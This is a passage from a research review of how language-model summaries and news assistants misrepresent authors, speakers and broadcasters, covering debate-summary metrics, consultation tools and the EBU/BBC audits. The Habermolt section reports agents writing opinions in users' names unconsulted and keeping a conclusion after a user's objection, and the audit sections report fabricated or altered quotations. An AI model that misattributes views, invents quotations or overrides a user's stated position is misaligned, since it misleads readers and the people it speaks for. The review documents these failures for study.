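*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) gives three reasons some researchers think models have largely solved summarisation: people tend to prefer the models' summaries to human ones, models used as judges also rate them higher, and the models' summaries contain fewer invented facts. All three could be true of summaries that overgeneralise. For example, a reader who has not seen the dulaglutide abstract might well prefer LLaMA's short, confident sentence.

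### Changes of tone and readers' decisions

A summary can also misrepresent the original author by changing the tone. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measured this in summaries of Amazon product reviews and media interviews. GPT-4o mini labelled each source text and its summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted any difference as a change of framing. This happened in 26.42% of cases, averaged over six models, most of them small. The two highest rates were for Qwen3 4B (45.9%) and Gemma 3 27B (41.9%), both on interviews. Newer models have since replaced these six as well.

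Labelling errors may account for some of these changes. GPT-4o mini's labels matched the reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. If its errors on a review and on the summary were independent, they alone could produce different labels for up to 15% of pairs, which is close to the 14.5% to 16% that three of the models scored on reviews. But when GPT-4o mini mislabels a review, it will often mislabel the summary in the same way, so the true effect of these errors is probably smaller.

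Some real changes of label are also harmless. One reviewer praised a tablet's price, apps and appearance, complained about its storage, speakers and battery, and decided to return it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary mentioned the apps and customisation, then the faults and the return. The label changed from neutral to negative, but the summary is reasonable, since the reviewer had decided to return the tablet.

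A peer reviewer objected that such shifts might be legitimate editorial judgment. Alessa and colleagues replied that a summary of a product review should preserve the writer's opinion, and that all parts of an interview are equally valid. The editor accepted the first argument but not the second, because summarising a text would be pointless if all its parts mattered equally.

To find out whether a changed tone affects decisions, the researchers showed 70 people either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or models' summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more. The paper's abstract says people were 32% more likely to buy after reading a model's summary, but 32 is the difference in percentage points, and the relative increase is about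 62%.

The abstract also doesn't mention that the researchers chose examples with extreme changes of framing, as UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* explains. In all of them, a neutral or negative review had become a positive summary. An earlier version of the paper shows that this happened to only about 4% of the reviews that the first four models summarised. Positive reviews became neutral far more often. The experiment shows that a badly distorted summary can change what people say they would buy, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary summary does.

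### Essays and opinion pieces

Few tests seem to cover summaries of a single author's essay, opinion piece or philosophical text, where the reasoning matters more than any finding. Peters and Chin-Yee left out opinion pieces, and their method of coding texts as generalised would be hard to apply to such writing. Essayists and philosophers mostly write in the present tense, make general claims and often say what people should do. The method treats these features as signs of generalisation, so almost every original would already count as generalised. A test would need to check whether each premise still supports the same conclusion and whether the summary keeps the author's concessions.

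Most related work on summarising arguments pools material from many people. *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, measures how well a set of summaries covers the main points in a collection of arguments. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) cites human evaluations that found models weak at summarising argumentative texts when this required logical understanding.

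The closest evidence on single-author essays comes from a study of editing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays for or against self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a draft after expert feedback. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model, with instructions ranging from improving the essay generally to correcting only its grammar. By a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, the models changed the essays more than the students had, and tended to move them all in the same direction.

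One student argued that since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. This reverses the premise but keeps most of the conclusion, so the student now appears to oppose the cars because their benefits at least equal their drawbacks. A critic could fairly call this argument confused, although the student didn't make it. The edit also deleted "perhaps".

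Another student listed objections to the cars, granted that both sides "make valid points" and favoured adopting them. GPT-5 mini's general revision removed that concession and most of the objections. It also added that continued investment and deployment were the responsible course, though the student had not mentioned investment in that passage. Abdulhai and colleagues present such passages as examples and measure the overall shift in meaning, so their results do not show how many of the 86 essays ended up with a different premise or conclusion.

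## Tests of summaries of debates with many speakers

A summary of a debate has to report each claim correctly and attribute it to the right person. Suppose three colleagues are discussing the office budget. John supports a proposal to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul calls the proposal a waste of money, and Ringo thinks the money should go on pastries. If a summary swaps John's and Paul's views, it includes every opinion but misrepresents two of the three speakers.

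Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, used this example to test two common measures of summary quality. ROUGE-2 counts the two-word sequences that a summary shares with the source text, and BERTScore compares the meanings of their words. Both gave the summary with the swapped positions a higher score than an accurate paraphrase:

| Summary | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore, whole discussion | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
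|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, in similar words | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's positions swapped | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The last column shows the researchers' own measure, which checks each speaker separately.

Swapping speakers is one of several ways a summary can misrepresent who said what. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a classification of errors in dialogue summaries, also lists "wrong linking", in which the summary wrongly connects items that all come from the conversation. In a "viewpoint distortion", the summary presents a speaker's claim as fact, for example by stating "The proposal is a waste of money" without attributing it to Paul.

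### Rebuilding each speech from the summary

To score a summary, Cunningham and colleagues first have a language model read the summary alone and write down what it attributes to one speaker: the issue, position, argument and proposal. BERTScore then compares this reconstruction with that person's actual speech. The summary's score is the average over all n speeches in the debate. If D is the summary, sᵢ a speech and R the reconstruction step, then:

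ŝᵢ = R(D, speaker i)

fidelity = (1/n) × Σ BERTScore(sᵢ, ŝᵢ)

A speaker whom the summary ignores gets a score near zero. A speaker who is given someone else's opinion gets a low score, so the swap in the doughnut example lowers the score far more than it did before. But the accurate paraphrase scores only 0.56, not much above the swap's 0.50. A middling score could therefore mean that the summary reworded a speech freely or that it got the speech wrong.

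The model Qwen3 30B made the reconstructions but wrote none of the summaries. Three experts checked what it had extracted for 30 speakers, and 96% of their judgments were favourable. When the researchers repeated the reconstruction with other models on a small sample, the scores agreed well.

The source texts were 1,242 speeches from 50 debates in the European Parliament in 2005 and 2006. The Parliament later stopped publishing translations of its transcripts, and the researchers wanted each debate both in its original languages and in English. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and two small open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3. Newer versions have since replaced the Claude and OpenAI models. Each model summarised every debate in four ways:

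- directly from the transcript
- directly, with an instruction to give all speakers equal attention
- in one stage, by summarising each speech separately and then combining the results
- in two stages, by summarising each speech, then merging all the issues, all the positions, all the arguments and all the proposals separately, and finally combining those four texts

### Speaking order

The researchers fitted an equation that predicts a speech's score, μ, from its place in the debate, x, which runs from 0 for the first speech to 1 for the last:

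ln(μ / (1 − μ)) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x²

For Claude Sonnet 4's direct summaries, the right-hand side is −0.174 − 4.410x + 3.311x². Putting the published coefficients into the equation gives these predicted scores:

| Model | Direct: first | Direct: middle | Direct: last | Two stages: first | Two stages: middle | Two stages: last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
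| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The Claude models represented the first speakers best, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured the last and left out many in the middle. GPT-5 treated speakers much more evenly. Some imbalance may be reasonable, because European Parliament debates usually open with the member responsible for the report, whose speech a summary should probably cover in detail. But this cannot fully explain the imbalance, because models given the same debates favoured different ends.

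Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change the imbalance in any of them. It also lowered GPT-5's scores for speakers throughout the debate, from about 0.42 to 0.28 for one in the middle. The request for accuracy in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests was a similarly general instruction, and it also failed to achieve its goal.

Summarising in two stages made the speakers' scores more even in all five models, though in GPT-5 and the Claude models this was partly because the first speakers' scores fell. Summarising in one stage made no significant difference to the imbalance in the Claude models and increased it in the small models. Phi-4's predicted score rose to 0.55 for the last speaker but stayed at 0.08 for speakers in the middle.

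### Language and party

Speakers of languages with fewer Wikipedia articles tended to get lower scores. The researchers used the number of articles as a rough guide to how much training text exists in each language. They had expected the effect to disappear when the models worked from the official English translations, but it did not. The effect was smaller than that of speaking order, and summarising in stages did not reliably reduce it.

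One possible reason is that the Parliament often translated through a third language, which may have lost some of the meaning. Another is that the measure always compares the English reconstruction with the speech in its original language, using software that works less well for languages with little training text. Some of the penalty may therefore come from the scoring rather than the summaries.

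The Claude models represented left-of-centre parties better than others, after allowing for speaking order. Phi-4 showed a similar pattern when it summarised in stages. Its direct summaries left out too many speakers for the researchers to compare parties.

Cunningham and colleagues used BERTScore's two components to separate omission from misrepresentation. Recall measures how much of the speech has a match in the reconstruction, so low recall means that the summary left things out. Precision measures how much of the reconstruction has a match in the speech, so low precision suggests that the summary attributed things to the speaker that they did not say. The left-of-centre parties' advantage was mainly in recall, meaning that the summaries included more of what their members said.

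The evidence on misrepresentation is weaker. When a summary ignored a speaker, the researchers set precision to 1 because the summary had attributed nothing false to that speaker. This is logical, but it gives a high average precision to a party whose members are often ignored, which could hide errors about its other members. A summary that reverses a speaker's position can also score quite well. If John supports the proposal, "John opposes the proposal to spend more money on doughnuts" still matches nearly every word he said. The study therefore gives good evidence that models leave some speakers out more than others, but it cannot show how often they misstate a speaker's view.

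### Comparing argument graphs

Leaving speakers out does not put words in their mouths, but it can misstate the debate as a whole. A proposal looks more popular than it was if the summary drops most of its opponents. The same three researchers and Antonio Rago developed a way to measure this in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, from April 2026. They turn the debate into a graph as follows:

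1. Each provision of the resolution under debate becomes a point on the graph, and so does each argument from the speeches.
2. A language model looks at pairs of statements and decides whether one supports the other, attacks it or does neither.
3. Each provision starts with a strength of 0.5 and each argument with 0.2. Support then raises a statement's strength and attacks lower it.
4. The researchers build a second graph from the summary and compare the strengths of the provisions.

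Two arguments on the same side, with strengths a and b, have a combined strength of a + b − ab. If a provision's supporters have a combined strength of v⁺ and its attackers v⁻, its final strength is:

0.5 + 0.5 × (v⁺ − v⁻)

A result above 0.5 means net support, and a result below 0.5 means net opposition. Applied to the doughnut proposal, the formula gives:

| Version | Support | Attack | Strength |
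|---|---|---|---|
| The actual discussion | John | Paul, Ringo | 0.42 |
| Ringo left out | John | Paul | 0.50 |
| Paul and Ringo left out | John | nobody | 0.60 |
| Ringo turned into a supporter | John, Ringo | Paul | 0.58 |
| John's and Paul's positions swapped | Paul | John, Ringo | 0.42 |

If a summary omits both attacks or adds an invented support, net opposition becomes net support. Arguments can also attack each other. If someone had rebutted Paul and the summary omitted the rebuttal, Paul's attack would count for too much and the proposal would look weaker than it was. But swapping John and Paul would not change the graph, because it does not record who made each argument, so only the reconstruction method would detect that error.

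The researchers compared Claude Sonnet's and Claude Haiku's summaries of two debates with the originals:

| Measure | Debate 1, Sonnet | Debate 1, Haiku | Debate 2, Sonnet | Debate 2, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Provisions still on the same side of 0.5 | 26% | 19% | 53% | 47% |
| Provisions within 0.1 of their original strength | 52% | 30% | 40% | 0% |

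The four summaries have nearly the same BERTScore, but the graphs suggest that all four distorted the balance of opinion. In the second debate, one provision called for continuing the Better Regulation programme. The provision's strength was 0.47 in the transcript, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. The graph of Haiku's summary had three direct supports for the provision and one attack, while the graph of Sonnet's had five supports and six attacks. One of Haiku's three supports was a sentence about what "the consensus seemed to be". This resembles the error De Morgan described, in which a critic assembles a view from different members of a party and attributes it to the whole party.

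These figures probably exaggerate the distortion, because some provisions changed sides by moving only slightly. In the first debate, Sonnet's summary kept 52% of the provisions within 0.1 of their original strength but only 26% on the same side, so at least a quarter of the provisions changed sides while moving no more than 0.1.

The formula also makes short texts look more one-sided than long ones. If 40 arguments supported a provision and 20 attacked it, each with a strength of 0.2, the provision's strength would be about 0.51, because each side's combined strength is close to the maximum of 1. A summary that kept four supporting arguments and two attacks would preserve the proportion but raise the provision's strength to 0.62. The researchers got similar results when they started the arguments at 0.15 or 0.25, but changing the starting strength does not remove this effect.

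The graphs also contain errors. Claude Haiku 4.5, which built them, matched the human label for 68% of 481 test pairs, while human coders agreed with each other on 77%. In the graph of Haiku's summary, a speaker's remark that isolation was not an option counts as support for Better Regulation, although the remark does not mention the programme and may not be about it.

The method also compares only the provisions. The researchers have not yet matched individual arguments in a debate with those in its summary, so they cannot tell which ones a model omitted or invented. If a summary omitted one attack and invented another, the two errors could cancel out.

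### Answers about meetings

*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) directly counted attributions to the wrong speaker, but in answers to questions rather than in summaries. Its system, built at Microsoft, looks for natural questions that meeting assistants answer badly. It tested three OpenAI models on transcripts of 12 design and research meetings and eight parliamentary sessions. A separate GPT-5.2 model graded the answers for faithfulness and completeness.

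GPT-5.2-chat failed on 5.2% of the questions, GPT-4.1 on 10.1% and GPT-4.1-mini on 15.3%. The testing system learned from each failure and kept searching for harder questions, so these are not failure rates for ordinary use. In a comparison on five transcripts, it found failures 2.5 times as often as a version that chose its targets at random.

The researchers sorted the 1,049 failures into types, including:

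| Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Turning a vague remark into a definite claim | 27% |
| Giving a statement to the wrong speaker | 16% |
| Presenting a tentative discussion as a decision | 13% |
| Inventing tasks or commitments | 10% |
| Giving a speaker the wrong reason or motive | 4% |

Attributing a statement to the wrong speaker made up 10.7% of GPT-5.2-chat's failures and 19.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's. Given the overall failure rates, the error affected roughly 0.6% of GPT-5.2-chat's answers and 3% of GPT-4.1-mini's. The grader should be fairly reliable at catching this error. When the researchers deliberately attributed statements to the wrong speaker in 95 correct answers, the grader marked 93 of them as failures.

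Parliamentary transcripts produced the fewest failures, perhaps because members speak in orderly turns. GPT-5.2-chat failed on 3.4% of questions about them, compared with 7.0% for design meetings. But 41% of its failures on these transcripts were severe, compared with 27% overall.

### Public consultations

Governments now use language models to analyse what thousands of people write in public consultations. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) tested a British government tool on a consultation about disability benefits. The tool lists the common themes in the answers to each question and marks which themes each answer contains. In the main test, reviewers checked the themes marked for 70,738 answers and left them unchanged for 73% of the answers. They added 19,047 themes that the tool had missed and removed 6,498 that they thought did not belong.

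The tool missed about 27 themes per 100 answers and wrongly attributed about nine, so omission was again the more common error. The true numbers may be higher, because reviewers saw the tool's choices before making their own and may have left doubtful ones unchanged. The people who wrote the answers did not check the results.

A Canadian case suggests that summaries may make a group seem to agree more than it does. In 2026 the government published an AI-assisted report on a consultation about its AI strategy, including 32 papers from an expert panel. According to *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026), the experts agreed that trust in AI was essential but disagreed about regulation. Some wanted to move quickly, while others warned that broad rules would hold back domestic companies. Geist says these disagreements largely disappeared from the government's summary, which presented trust as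 a settled objective.

It is unclear whether the models caused this. Geist's own comparison relied on summaries from ChatGPT and Perplexity. Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, points out that people put a spin on things all the time. BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start* says the ministry did not specify how its staff had checked the models' text. An official could have softened an accurate summary, or approved one that the models had already softened.

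### How participants judged their own representation

Researchers have rarely asked people whether a model represented them correctly. In the largest study to do so, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 4,500 Americans each wrote an opinion on one of ten questions and then rated a model's summary of other people's opinions on the same question. The ratings therefore measure whether the summary covered views like theirs, not whether it reported their own words accurately.

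The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score how well summaries by 18 larger models represented individual opinions. On tariffs, the opinions of people who thought that most Americans disagreed with them were represented less well than others' opinions, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. On how AI changes people's lives, the gap was about 0.02. The gap was in the same direction for every summarising model, but the gaps are small and the measure is rough. The trained model's scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with people's ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model.

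A model can also give minorities too much weight. The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, uses group members' opinions to write a statement for the group, then revises it after they criticise the draft. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the first statements represented majority and minority views in proportion to how many members held them, while the revised ones tended to overweight the minority.

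More than 56% of participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, but someone could endorse a group statement that contains none of their reasons. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) argues that endorsement is not enough and that participants must also be able to trace and contest how the system represents their contributions.

People checking a text about themselves notice things that an outside reader would miss. In *Summaries, Highlights, and Action items* (2023), people read a model's recaps of their own meetings. Four found that the recaps used the wrong pronouns for them. One participant couldn't understand a passage until they saw from the original context that it was about a software fault, and thought the model might have mixed up two parts of the discussion.

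The most direct evidence comes from *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), which describes a website where AI agents debate on behalf of their users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes and writes opinions in the user's name, often while the user is away. Only 8 of 91 users ever revised an opinion, but many of the others may never have looked, so this doesn't show that they were satisfied.

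The agents often seem to have supplied the opinions themselves. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the words "Technical safety governance is", although almost all the agents had substantial notes about their users. Opinions written after an interview on the topic varied more.

The researchers recorded 15 complaints in which users told an agent what it had got wrong. The sample is small, and it is unrepresentative because about half the complaints followed an email that drew attention to opinions with a high risk of error. One common complaint was that the agent had overstated a user's view. Users changed "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure", and "always" to "generally". The website's instructions probably contributed, because they required agents to state a clear position and banned "however" and other hedges.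 Other users complained that the agent had committed them to one option when they also favoured a second, such as releasing some AI models openly after a delay.

Users' complaints did not always help. One user objected to an opinion in favour of world government, pointing out that central planning had failed in the USSR. The agent accepted the point about the USSR in its new version but kept the conclusion, and the user gave up.

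## Audits of AI assistants that report the news

Broadcasters, like Habermolt's users, can tell when an AI system has credited them with something they didn't say. In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organised a large test of whether AI assistants do this. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, rated four assistants' answers to questions about the news. The EBU published the results that October in *News Integrity in AI Assistants*.

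### How the journalists rated the answers

Each broadcaster put the same 30 core questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the organisers did not choose them to provoke mistakes. Each prompt began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test. ChatGPT used GPT-4o and Gemini used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models have since replaced both.

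In all, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to the core questions without knowing which assistant had written them. For each aspect of an answer, such as accuracy or sourcing, they chose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An issue was significant if it materially affected that aspect, for example if an inaccuracy could materially mislead the reader. Staff at each broadcaster then checked the evidence for every significant issue.

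This table shows the share of answers with significant issues. The quotation figures cover only the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, and the editorialising figures cover only the 2,221 that referred to the broadcaster's content.

| Measure | All | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Gemini | Range between broadcasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct quotations | 12% | 4% | 11% | 11% | 20% | 2–25% |
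| Opinion and fact | 6% | 6% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 1–17% |
| Editorialising | 6% | 3% | 4% | 7% | 11% | 2–15% |
| Any significant issue | 45% | 37% | 36% | 30% | 76% | 26–67% |

Some of the variation between broadcasters is chance. Each set of ratings averaged only about 46 answers with quotations, so the results could easily have ranged from 2% to nearly 25% even if the underlying error rate had been the same for every broadcaster. But chance cannot explain the range for significant issues of any kind, which was 26% to 67%. With about 118 answers per set, chance would produce a range of only roughly 36% to 54%.

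The rest of the variation could come from the assistants, which may handle some languages and websites better than others, or from the journalists, who may have been stricter in some newsrooms. The organisers gave all the journalists written instructions, videos and examples, but do not report how often two journalists agreed about the same answer.

The raters also had a stake in the outcome. Public broadcasters want more control over how AI companies use their work, and CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part, was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. But the raters knew their own reporting well, which helps in spotting misattributions.

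### Quotations, opinions and editorialising

The journalists checked whether quotations matched the cited source and whether the assistant had named the right person. They found significant problems in 128 answers and lesser ones in another 291, so about 40% of the answers with quotations had some fault. In 87 of the 128, the problem involved the broadcaster's own content. These are counts of answers, so they don't show what share of individual quotations were wrong. Copilot's rate may be low partly because its answers were short and had less room for several quotations.

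The measure for opinion and fact combines two errors. In one, the assistant states someone's opinion as fact, without attributing it. Copilot told Czech Radio that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history", an opinion that the politician Alexandr Vondra had given in an interview. In the other error, the assistant attributes an opinion to the wrong person. ChatGPT told the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT that President Zelensky had called Ukraine's minerals deal with the United States "balanced and fair". The cited article correctly attributed those words to his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. The published figures do not show how many of the 176 answers with significant problems contained each error.

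A smaller study from the same summer found many cases of opinions stated as facts. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States, and asked questions that a reporter might ask. Of the 40 answers, 12 had unsupported content. One answer stated a senator's opinion about TikTok's dangers, given at a hearing, as fact. In another, ChatGPT invented a motive for American lawmakers by presenting the possible ban as their response to Chinese policy, a claim absent from the document it cited.

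NotebookLM, which cites its sources, had unsupported content in 2 of 15 answers, compared with 10 of 25 for the other two tools. With so few answers, all judged by one person, that difference could be due to chance. Hagar and colleagues present their results as a guide to the types of error, not as precise rates.

Editorialising means adding words that imply a judgment absent from the source. The audit counted this only if readers might attribute the judgment to the broadcaster. ChatGPT wrote that Trump had often used "simplistic, even flawed" methods to set tariffs, citing the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. A reader who trusted the citation would think RTBF had taken a side, and a supporter of the tariffs could attack the broadcaster for a criticism it never made.

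### Why 45% is not a rate of misrepresented arguments

News reports of the audit mostly led with the finding that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the largest contributor, with significant issues in 31% of answers. An answer that reported everyone's views correctly but didn't link to a source would count towards the 45%. So would a serious factual error that misrepresents nobody's argument, such as Copilot's answer that Francis was the current pope, which also gave the date of his death.

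Some of the sourcing faults are misattributions. In 54% of its answers, Gemini named a broadcaster as its source but linked to a different one or to nothing. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers. For example, Gemini told CBC that "CBC News emphasizes" the role of human-caused climate change in the Los Angeles fires. None of its five links led to CBC, whose journalists could find such statements only in interviews with experts. The EBU suggests that the request to use a broadcaster's sources may have encouraged this wording.

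On the three measures closest to attribution, 128 answers had significant problems with quotations, 176 with separating opinion from fact and 141 with editorialising. The EBU does not report how many answers appear in more than one of these groups, so the share of all answers with at least one of the three problems could be anywhere from about 6%, if the groups overlap as much as possible, to about 16%, if they don't overlap at all. This range is only a rough guide to misattribution, because it includes opinions stated as facts and leaves out misattributions that the journalists recorded only under accuracy or sourcing.

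The rate also depends on the questions. Many had short factual answers, which give an assistant little chance to misstate anyone's reasoning. Of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, 9% had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 40% of those about whether Hungary's then prime minister, Viktor Orbán, was a dictator. Someone who mainly asks about political disputes can therefore expect a higher error rate than the average, although not all of the errors will be misattributions.

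### Four misattributions

The Georgian broadcaster GPB asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Perplexity replied that GPB's website, 1tv.ge, had no information on this and concluded, "Therefore, according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute." The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide that classifies the errors, lists this as a failure of reasoning. The answer also puts words in GPB's mouth, since GPB's silence was compatible with either answer.

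Perplexity's answer at least included its reasoning, so a careful reader could see the mistake. If it had given only the conclusion, readers would have had to search GPB's website to find out that no such denial existed. Assistants can also be wrong that an outlet hasn't covered a topic. Perplexity's answer to one question was that the Portuguese broadcaster RTP had no information on why people hate Tesla, but RTP had published articles on this.

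When the Swedish broadcaster SVT asked whether Orbán was a dictator, Gemini began by saying that SVT and others reported widespread criticism of him. It later wrote that "critics, including SVT and other news sources," argued that his reforms had undermined democratic institutions. Gemini had attributed to SVT an opinion that SVT had reported from others. By the end, it counted SVT among the commentators who "point out" that Orbán was dismantling liberal democracy, and the link after that sentence led to an American think tank. This could seriously damage a broadcaster that has to be impartial, and SVT called it "deeply troubling".

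The BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. Sharon Graham, the head of Unite, had told the BBC that the union's members could not afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Under the heading "Key Quotes", Perplexity quoted her as objecting to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". It replaced nearly every phrase with a near-synonym, as if it had paraphrased her and then added quotation marks.

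Most of the altered quotation would be fair as a paraphrase, but "compensation" is narrower than "mitigation". A council could mitigate the cuts by phasing them in or offering the workers other jobs, without compensating anyone. Readers could therefore think that Graham was asking only for money. The same answer contained two more quotations, one attributed to the union and one to the council, that the BBC could not find anywhere.

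ChatGPT told the Spanish broadcaster RTVE that Jordan Bardella, a possible candidate in France's 2027 presidential election, lacked "experience". According to RTVE, the source ChatGPT cited suggests that he lacks "preparation". The toolkit classifies this as a lack of fidelity to the source. The paraphrase still criticises Bardella but for a different reason, which could produce a straw man. His supporters could answer the charge of inexperience by listing the posts he has held, without showing that he was prepared to be president.

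The audit's figures for quotations and for opinion and fact would miss some of the four cases. The toolkit puts the cases about GPB and Bardella under accuracy, which also covers wrong dates and outdated facts, so the published results don't show how common such cases are.

### Possible causes

Some errors may have come from other people's reports. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling the American tariffs a "stupid trade war". He had actually said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news organisations had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and Radio-Canada thinks ChatGPT probably got the phrase from them. People changed Al Gore's remark about the internet in a similar way, without using a language model.

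An assistant may also attribute a familiar argument to an article that doesn't contain it. ChatGPT attributed the claim that Orbán had weakened judicial independence to Janne Toivonen, a journalist at the Finnish broadcaster Yle, but the cited article did not discuss this. It is a common criticism of Orbán, so ChatGPT could have drawn it from its training data or from another website, although the audit was not designed to find out which.

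The EBU's report includes no replies from the companies, but it cites OpenAI research that offers a partial explanation. According to that research, training and testing reward models for guessing instead of admitting uncertainty. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions in the audit. In GPB's case, a correct answer would have stopped after reporting that the website had no information.

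### Changes between the BBC's two rounds

The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024, so its results from the two rounds give some idea of whether the assistants had improved. The comparison covers 362 answers from the first round and 237 from the second:

| Significant issues | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
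| Opinion and fact | 12% | 3% |

Problems with opinion and fact fell the most in proportion, from about 43 answers (12%) to about seven (3%). That fall is too large to be chance alone, but the change in accuracy could be. Accuracy did not improve for ChatGPT or Perplexity. Editorialising also declined, and the journalists had the impression that the assistants were adding fewer opinionated conclusions.

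Better models could explain the improvement between the two rounds, but so could changes in the questions and method. The international audit's organisers had to choose their questions further in advance, so fewer were about developing stories, which assistants handle badly. The method and definitions also differed slightly. The first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones, but that should have made improvement harder, if anything.

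The results come only from the BBC, whose 3% rate for confusing opinion and fact in the second round was half the average for all the broadcasters. One broadcaster recorded 17%. The comparison also does not cover quotations. It is good evidence that the assistants confused opinion and fact less often in their answers to the BBC, but weaker evidence that they had become better at reporting people's views in general.

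### Audits from 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the audit's ratings of quotations and opinions using models from 2026. When the EBU (2025) published the results, it said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still citing the October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10% of respondents to a large international survey were using chatbots for news. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has started its own series of tests, beginning with *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

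The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Like the EBU's 45%, this figure combines several kinds of fault. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, but some factual errors, such as a wrong polling date, don't misrepresent anyone's view.

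*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed of the newer audits, gives a better picture of factual accuracy. It tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reports in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0% and GPT-5 85.0%. In a later check, accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower on average when the chatbots had to answer in their own words. A chatbot could score well on such questions and still attribute opinions to the wrong people.

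Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) attributes about 39% of the chatbots' errors to a failure to find a suitable source. In another 33%, the chatbot answered from a different source on the same subject. For instance, a BBC Hindi article put Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but a chatbot found an English-language industry website and answered 10%. If it had credited the 10% figure to the BBC, it would have misattributed the website's claim.

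The researchers also changed one detail in some of the questions, sometimes by attributing something to the wrong person. The four chatbots tested this way scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions. On the altered questions, Grok 4 got 70% right, Gemini 3 Pro 55%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46% and GPT-5 19%. Claude flagged 78% of the false details, so noticing one did not guarantee a correct answer. The results do not separate false attributions from other false details, but they suggest a risk with a question like "Why did SVT call Orbán a dictator?", which contains a misattribution. A chatbot that accepts it may invent SVT's reasons.

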